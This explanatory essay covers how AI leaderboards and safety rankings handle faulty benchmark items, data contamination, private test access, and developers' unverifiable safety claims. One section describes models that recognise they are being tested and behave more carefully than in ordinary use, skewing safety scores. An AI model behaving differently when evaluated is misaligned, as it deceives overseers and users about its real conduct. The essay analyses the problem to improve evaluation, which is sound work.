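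Repairing the faulty problems lost much less precision than removing them would have. Dropping all 147 would have left 203 problems, which for a model with 80% accuracy would mean a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 2.2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that all the models scored higher on the new version but ranked similarly. The errors had therefore distorted the scores as measures of mathematical ability more than they had changed the order of the models.

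Faulty problems may also have misled forecasters. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported that 165 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, or 57%, had been solved at least once by any model. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would never get past 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of problems, which seemed cautious when the original estimate was 7%. The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving about 57% without any. Models may have solved some of the faulty problems, so the match between the two percentages could be a coincidence. But a shortage of problems with correct answer keys may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' ability.

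The work needed for a repair depends on the type of fault. By January 2026, Epoch AI had already found faults in two problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest group, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI only had to regrade the stored answers, and five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 entries each gained a correct answer. The other was in the problem's wording, so the models had to try again. Epoch AI re-ran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved the corrected problem. Each model it did not re-run could have gained at most one problem out of 48, or 2.1 percentage points.

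In 2025, the company Hugging Face replaced the grader for the hard questions its Open LLM Leaderboard took from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The old grader had rejected many correct answers because of how models had written them, for instance when it couldn't read the form of a correct expression. After Hugging Face marked the answers again, some models moved more than 200 places. Dropping MATH would also have removed the bad marks, but replacing the grader kept the leaderboard's only dedicated mathematics test and required no new questions.

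### The price of removal

The usual remedy for a question that has leaked or that nobody can repair is to remove it. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, cutting a test from 500 questions to 200 raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.8 and widens the 95% margin from ±3.5 points to ±5.5.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much the leak helped. Suppose a fraction f of the questions has leaked, and the leak raises a model's accuracy on them by b. Keeping them inflates the score by f·b. Removing them eliminates this bias but increases the variance. If the leaked questions are typical of the rest, removal gives a smaller average squared error when

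(f·b)² > [p(1 − p)/n] · [f/(1 − f)]

If 300 of 500 questions have leaked and accuracy is 80%, removing them is better when the leak raises accuracy on those questions by more than about 3.7 points. If 50 have leaked, the threshold is about six points, or three extra correct answers out of 50. A model that has memorised the answers will gain far more than that, but one that has only seen a related discussion may not.

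When a compiler compares two models on the same test, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to rank them. If every model fails a task because its tests are impossible to pass, deleting it increases the leader's margin and the margin of error by the same proportion, so the ranking is unaffected. The faulty tasks worth removing are those that some models pass for the wrong reason.

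*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that combining many separate benchmarks into a composite score should improve the estimate of an ability even when each benchmark has problems. This works well for unrelated errors, such as wrong answer keys in different tests. Leaks are less likely to cancel out, because a developer that filters its training data carelessly may let in the answers to many public benchmarks at once, and nearly all of those leaks will raise its models' scores.

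### One clean set or one for each model

The threshold above assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the others. They will often be easier, because older questions have had more time to spread and benchmark authors tend to write harder ones as models improve. Models have also seen different questions, depending on when and how their developers trained them.

Suppose a benchmark has 300 older questions and 200 newer, harder ones. Without any leak, two equally good models, A and B, would each get 90% of the older questions and 65% of the newer ones right, for an overall score of 80%. But A was trained on the older questions, which raises its accuracy on them to 98%.

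| Treatment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 500 questions | 84.8% | 80% |
| Remove from each model's test the questions it has seen | 65% | 80% |
| Remove from both tests the questions that either has seen | 65% | 65% |

If each model is scored only on questions it hasn't seen, A's unfair lead of five points becomes an unfair deficit of 15, because A now faces only the hard questions. Developers could also easily exploit this method if the compiler relied on them to declare what their models had seen. A developer whose model got 400 of 500 questions right could declare 50 of the 100 it got wrong contaminated and raise its score from 80% to 88.9%.

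A common clean set treats both models alike, but its scores are no longer comparable with published ones. The set also shrinks quickly as the number of models grows. If ten models have each seen a different random tenth of a 500-question benchmark, only about 174 questions are new to all of them. A single badly contaminated model can leave too few questions to test any of the models well, so the compiler may do better to leave out that model than to delete the questions.

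Comparing the models two at a time is a compromise. Any two of those ten models have about 405 unseen questions in common, and the compiler can combine the pairwise results into one ranking. Because the models in each pair are compared on a different set of questions, the results may conflict, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. This is most likely when the models are close, in which case the compiler should probably show them as tied anyway.

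### Private tests and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks, but it also keeps the public from looking for faults. FrontierMath, for example, has released 12 of its problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the whole set, yet its errors went uncorrected for more than a year. Publishing questions doesn't guarantee that their faults are found quickly either. The faulty SWE-bench tasks were public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit. But outsiders could have found those faults, and anyone can now check OpenAI's examples.

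Keeping questions secret also makes testing harder, because the tester normally has to send them to the developer's own servers. Epoch AI tested one DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security, but those servers failed so often that it used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290. The smaller sample increases the standard error by about 70%.

The most serious dispute over FrontierMath was about who else had the questions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI hadn't properly told the contributing mathematicians about the funding, although it had required them to keep their problems secret.

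Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. But it needed written permission from OpenAI, one of the companies on the leaderboard, to show the problems to anyone else, including an outside auditor.

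Epoch AI had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments on the post and said that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work". He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and supported the separate set of withheld solutions. Epoch AI's lead mathematician personally believed that o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

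Critics answered that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its verbal promise, and that it could gain an advantage even if it did. A developer with the questions and answers can score every experimental model on them and keep the changes that help, without training on the problems. Testing private variants on Arena gave companies the same advantage, but here only one company had it. Defenders could reasonably reply that the benchmark might not have existed without OpenAI's money, and that Epoch AI was free to publish results that embarrassed its sponsor.

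The withheld solutions provide some evidence of whether access inflated OpenAI's scores. If it did, OpenAI's models should do better on problems whose solutions the company had. Epoch AI made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro and, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both comparisons used the original version of the benchmark, which contained errors.

| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch AI withheld them |
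|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Only the first row fits the critics' suspicion. The differences in the other two are in the opposite direction. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest advantage. The ten-point gap in the first row, for example, has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The withheld problems may also differ in difficulty from the others. In Tier 4 they were probably easier, since access to solutions is unlikely to make a model worse.

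Results from other companies' models would help show whether OpenAI's gap comes from difficulty or access. If a model from Google or Anthropic also solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second, the gap would be due to difficulty. If it solved equal shares of both, OpenAI's gap would look more suspicious. Tier 4 is a better test than Tiers 1–3 because OpenAI never received its withheld problems. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had every problem and lacked only the 53 solutions, which it could have tried to work out itself.

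The dispute is a good reason to rank models on the withheld problems alone when the difference matters, despite the loss of precision. With 53 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is almost seven points, so this ranking would be useful for checking a large claim but would help little in separating the leaders. It would have been better to withhold more solutions from the start. A benchmark's owner could also let outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old questions when new ones replace them.

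Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* sells access to the programs that check solutions to a later set of unsolved mathematics problems, and commits to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". This prevents one sponsor from having an advantage, but companies that can't afford the fee are still at a disadvantage.

Unsolved problems avoid much of the conflict between keeping questions secret and letting others check them, because there is no known answer to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the questions can be public and marking needs no answer key. Part of a solution may still be in the literature, and they warn that controlled testing can't remove that kind of contamination. They gave five models a budget of $300 per problem.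 GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four models solved none, so the test couldn't rank those four.

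## Safety rankings and facts only the developer can check

No program can confirm that a company handles a dangerous model carefully, so compilers of safety rankings have to combine evidence that outsiders can check to very different degrees. Anyone with access to a released model can test its behaviour, for example by asking it for help with a crime. Anyone can also read the company's published commitments, such as a promise to hold back a model that passes a danger threshold, but they can't tell from the text whether the company will keep the promise. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for internal facts, such as what data it trained on, how well it protects the model's files from theft, what has gone wrong, and what its staff do with unreleased models.

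### What three rankings count

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses all three kinds of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

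*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies only on disclosure, using 100 indicators of whether a company has made particular information public.

AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, grades models only on their behaviour. For its first full version, released in December 2024, MLCommons sent each model about 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard and used other AI models to judge the answers. The grades run from Poor to Excellent. A model earned Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its answers were unsafe, while the lower grades depended on how it compared with a reference system.

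| Ranking | Tested behaviour | Published commitments | Internal facts | If a company discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the company reports them | The experts decide |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | No | Only whether they are public | Only whether they are public | No points |
| AILuminate | Yes | No | No | No effect, if testers can use the model |

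Changing the evidence used can reverse a safety ranking. The next table compares the AI Safety Index's overall results with those of two Stanford benchmarks that count towards only one of the index's six domains. HELM Safety combines five tests, most of which check how a model responds to harmful requests. AIR-Bench measures how many of 5,694 such requests a model refuses.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench |
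|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | none | none |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A ranking based on either benchmark alone would put a company with a D- in first place and omit Meta. Benchmarks have little influence on the overall grade. They make up four of the nine indicators in their domain, so they would determine about 7% of the total if the experts weighted those indicators equally.

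Z.ai's lead on AIR-Bench does not show that it is safer than Anthropic. A model that refused nearly every request would do very well on AIR-Bench. Z.ai's model also scored 0.46, the lowest of the eight, on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, so some of its lead may come from refusing too much. A test of refusals also can't show whether a company would notice that someone had stolen its model.

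The institute prints the parts of each benchmark score, so readers can check the arithmetic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a HELM Safety average of 0.87, but that covers only four of its five results. The fifth, on social bias, is 0.00, and including it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh. Leaving it out was probably right. Each question in that test has three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get about a third of them right, and a zero suggests that the marking failed. But the table doesn't mention the exclusion. Gemini's overall AIR-Bench score of 0.77 also can't be an average of its four category scores, because all four are higher, ranging from 0.81 to 0.85.

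Readers can't check the experts' grades in the same way, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the experts chose their own weights. Small gaps in the overall scores mean very little. If one of five experts grading a domain raised a company's grade by one step, such as from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

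### How the rankings treat silence

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety, because companies control what they disclose.

Companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their models' files, so the institute leaves out this important subject and looks instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks. This is reasonable for a comparison, because an indicator with no data can't distinguish the companies. But a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards, and even a high grade would be no evidence that the company was protected against such theft.

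The institute treats companies' silence in different ways on the subjects it keeps. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published nothing about testing their latest models for dangerous capabilities, and all three received an F for risk assessment. The grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", but silence is evidence only that there was no credible assessment. Silence helps a company on another indicator, where the institute assumes that outsiders can't download or retrain its leading model if the company publishes nothing about it.

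Both assumptions can be sensible, depending on what outsiders would notice. People would have noticed if a company had released its leading model for download, so silence is good evidence that it hasn't. But a company can test a model for weeks, or not at all, without outsiders being able to tell. As with a missing benchmark result, a pessimistic assumption is fairest when the company could easily have provided evidence.

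The experts disagreed about how to interpret missing information. In judging whether employees can safely raise concerns, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The lack of reports is weak evidence that employees can speak up safely, since those who have no safe way to complain may not complain at all.

Stanford CRFM avoids these judgements by giving no points when a developer discloses nothing. This rule is simple and easy to defend, but it rewards disclosure regardless of what the developer discloses. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives the example of an indicator for whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, such as labelling training examples. A developer that disclosed very low wages would earn the same point as one that paid well.

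Even a pure measure of disclosure is hard to follow over time. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That year, CRFM also added new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time. The newcomers alone can't plausibly explain the fall, because if the other nine companies had averaged 58, all four newcomers would have had to score about zero to bring the average down to 40. But the harder indicators may explain some of it, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of how much less companies now disclose.

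The AI Safety Index also mixes measures of safety with rewards for working or agreeing with the institute. Of its ten indicators for information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

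Answering the survey can hurt a company, though. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished examining its latest model only after many of its own staff were using it. The institute criticised the timing and recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't say when their outside tests finished, and neither received the same recommendation. The answer can't have hurt OpenAI much, since it still led the domain for risk assessment, but a company that noticed this might leave the question blank next time.

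### Subjects that only developers can report

Excluding everything that depends on a developer's word would do little harm where outsiders can run the tests, but it would remove whole subjects from a broader account of AI's effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers compared their own models with other companies'.

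The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The researchers gave each source a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 means the source didn't report on the subject, 1 means it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 means it gave a result with little explanation, and 3 means it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

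Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The gap overstates how much better outsiders are at reporting. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject and kept only those that had passed peer review. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not whether the evaluation was good. Still, the averages for individual companies show that developers report on some subjects much more than others.

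| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders can study bias and harmful content by using the model, for instance by sending it the same job application under different names and comparing the answers. They can't find out this way where the training data came from, how many people labelled it, what those people earned, or how much electricity the training took. Only about 15 of the 186 developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it. A ranking that excluded self-reports would therefore lose almost all the evidence on labour and much of the evidence on data sources, costs and emissions.

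Developers seem to withhold environmental information mostly by choice. Among the models in the study, the four released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental reporting, while the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. One employee of a developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Some developers may also lack the facts, because they rent computers from providers who won't say exactly where the data centre is. If a compiler drops emissions from a ranking because hardly anyone reports them, the ranking helps the companies that stopped reporting avoid looking bad. Keeping the column and leaving it blank for those companies would show readers that the information is missing.

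Dropping a subject from a ranking can also encourage companies to make bad trade-offs. Stanford HAI points to research in which gains in privacy made models less fair, and gains in safety made them less accurate. A company that improves its score on a subject the ranking counts may be making its models worse on one the ranking leaves out.

### Admissions and assurances

A leaderboard compiler who keeps developers' safety claims doesn't have to trust them all equally. A developer normally has more to gain from calling its model safe than from calling it dangerous, so an admission of danger is usually more credible than an assurance of safety.

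Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If it could, the developer admits this 60% of the time and otherwise says the model is safe. If it couldn't, the developer raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After an admission, the reader should think the capability is 92% likely (0.60 divided by 0.65). After an assurance, the reader should think it is 30% likely (0.40 divided by 1.35). An admission therefore raises the reader's estimate by 42 percentage points, while an assurance lowers it by only 20.

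Many announcements contain both findings that restrict a release and findings that permit it. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta found its Muse Spark model met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards, and that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" afterwards. The first finding meant Meta needed working safeguards before it could release the model, so Meta had little reason to invent it. The second allowed the release, so it most needs an outside check.

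One objection is that alarming claims are good publicity. A warning that a model can break into computers also advertises its capability to customers and investors, and may help the case for rules that would burden smaller competitors. If publicity raised the rate of false alarms in the example from 5% to 30%, the reader's estimate that the model is unsafe would be 67% after an admission, instead of 92%. An assurance would also become slightly less informative, leaving the estimate at 36%, because developers of safe models would give one less often.

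Anthropic's Mythos is a good test of the objection. The company reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and that it could write working attacks without human guidance. This was a serious warning, but it was also good publicity. Such claims carry risks for the company, however. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. The people who maintain the software can also confirm each vulnerability, so readers don't have to guess at Anthropic's motives.

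A developer that admits something about its own conduct is much less likely to be seeking publicity than one that makes a dramatic claim about what its model can do. Nobody buys a model because its developer tested it too late or its safeguards failed, so OpenAI's answer about the timing of its outside tests deserves more credit than a dramatic capability claim. An admission also deserves more credit if it obliges the company to delay a release or pay for new safeguards. Claims deserve the least credit when they require no such sacrifice and concern models that nobody outside the company can use.

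A ranking can also discourage companies from disclosing problems. If a company's grade drops whenever it reports a dangerous capability, the easiest way to protect the grade is to test less thoroughly. It would be better to grade how well the company tested separately from what it found.

### When a model recognises the test

Independent tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with an ordinary user. The tester would then report a score that is accurate for the test but doesn't describe how the model behaves in use.

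Suppose model A helps with 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use but only 1% of those it recognises as part of a test. If it recognises 60% of a test's prompts, it will score 2.6%. Model B never recognises tests and helps with 3% of harmful requests in both settings. A therefore ranks as safer on the test, although B is safer in ordinary use.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without seeing the questions. Evaluators have started to check for this directly. Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations that examined Muse Spark before its release, tested whether the model could recognise an evaluation. Testers can also make their prompts look more like real use.

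The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. Only the developer has those conversations, and it can't simply publish them because they contain customers' private and business information. The best evidence of how a model behaves in use is therefore often held inside the company, and outsiders need access to the company to check it.

### Assessors inside the companies

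Outside testers have worked with unreleased models for some time, on terms the developer sets. To measure what a model knows about weapons, for example, they need a version that doesn't refuse to answer, which only the developer can supply. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had given testers such versions of their latest models. Google DeepMind gave testers access with the relevant safety filters switched off, which doesn't remove the model's training to refuse.

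OpenAI also controlled much of what testers could publish. It required its approval before testers published findings from before a release, and it had the final say over what appeared in its own safety reports. After one such review, the nonprofit evaluator METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. Every outside tester could make a statement like this, which is useful because readers can't see what a company has removed.

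Two recent arrangements go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on agreed topics and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

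OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter more than the redactions. If a report about a model comes out three months late, the company may already have replaced the model, and buyers will have made their decisions without it. The agreed topics matter too, because an assessor that can publish everything it finds may still not be allowed to examine the areas where the model has problems. Readers therefore need to know what each agreement covers, how long OpenAI delayed each report, and whether the assessor thinks the redactions affect its conclusions.

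Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Payment can also weaken an assessor's independence, because even an honest assessor has a reason to want the next contract. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside testers, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It said that METR had no financial ties to the company, but did not say the same of Apollo Research.

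METR now works inside both companies, which should make its findings easier to compare. But a mistake in its methods could also affect the evidence about two leading developers at once.

Embedded assessors could check several things that people who compile rankings currently have to take on trust: whether a company released the same version that it tested, whether its list of incidents is complete, and whether its models behave in use as they do in tests. For example, Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, but outsiders could not confirm that the changes were minor.

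For now, internal facts confirmed by an assessor with access would cover only a few companies. A compiler who counted only those facts would have none for most of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Counting all internal facts equally would give a company's press release as much weight as METR's findings. The practical answer is to show each internal fact with its source and give more weight to those that an assessor with access has confirmed.

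### What an auditor can confirm

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements voluntary commitments from a White House accord in September. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index are not among the six.

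The task force's minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until those standards exist, auditors will have no common basis for assessing the companies, and "audited" could mean something different at each one. It would be premature for a ranking to give every audited company the same credit.

An Illinois law, SB 315, specifies audit requirements in more detail. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

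The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework, the document describing how it will manage serious risks. This would close the gap between what a company promises and what it does. That is an improvement, but it would not show that the promises are adequate, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a strict one.

Companies can also rewrite their safety promises. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. A compiler who gives credit for an audit should therefore also grade the safety framework the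 auditor used and record its version.

### Confirmation without publication

A rule that excluded every unpublished result would leave out true results that are too dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, which could help attackers.

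Britain's cybersecurity agency, which has no stake in either AI company, supported their central claim. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that the agency had confirmed the companies' discovery as new and valid, and had said that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency agreed with the companies that there was no immediate threat. Without this independent support, people would normally suspect two AI companies announcing a frightening discovery of seeking publicity.

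The companies told the US government about the work, and the government then briefed the agency, so the agency's confirmation isn't completely independent of theirs. Both companies also moved up their switch to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027, which suggests they believe the discovery is real.

The confirmation supports fewer conclusions than a published result would. It shows that the weaknesses are real, but not which company's discovery was more impressive or how much the models contributed compared with the people working with them. A capability leaderboard could reasonably list the result as confirmed, but it would have no basis for scoring it or for ranking one company's model above the other's.

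The same method would suit safety tests whose details could help criminals, such as tests of how well a model can guide someone through making a virus. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already run some of these tests, and OpenAI says the institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. They could still publish a short statement giving the model version, the developer's claim, and the access they had when they checked it. A leaderboard's compiler could then count that claim as verified, but would have no reason to do the same for the developer's other claims.
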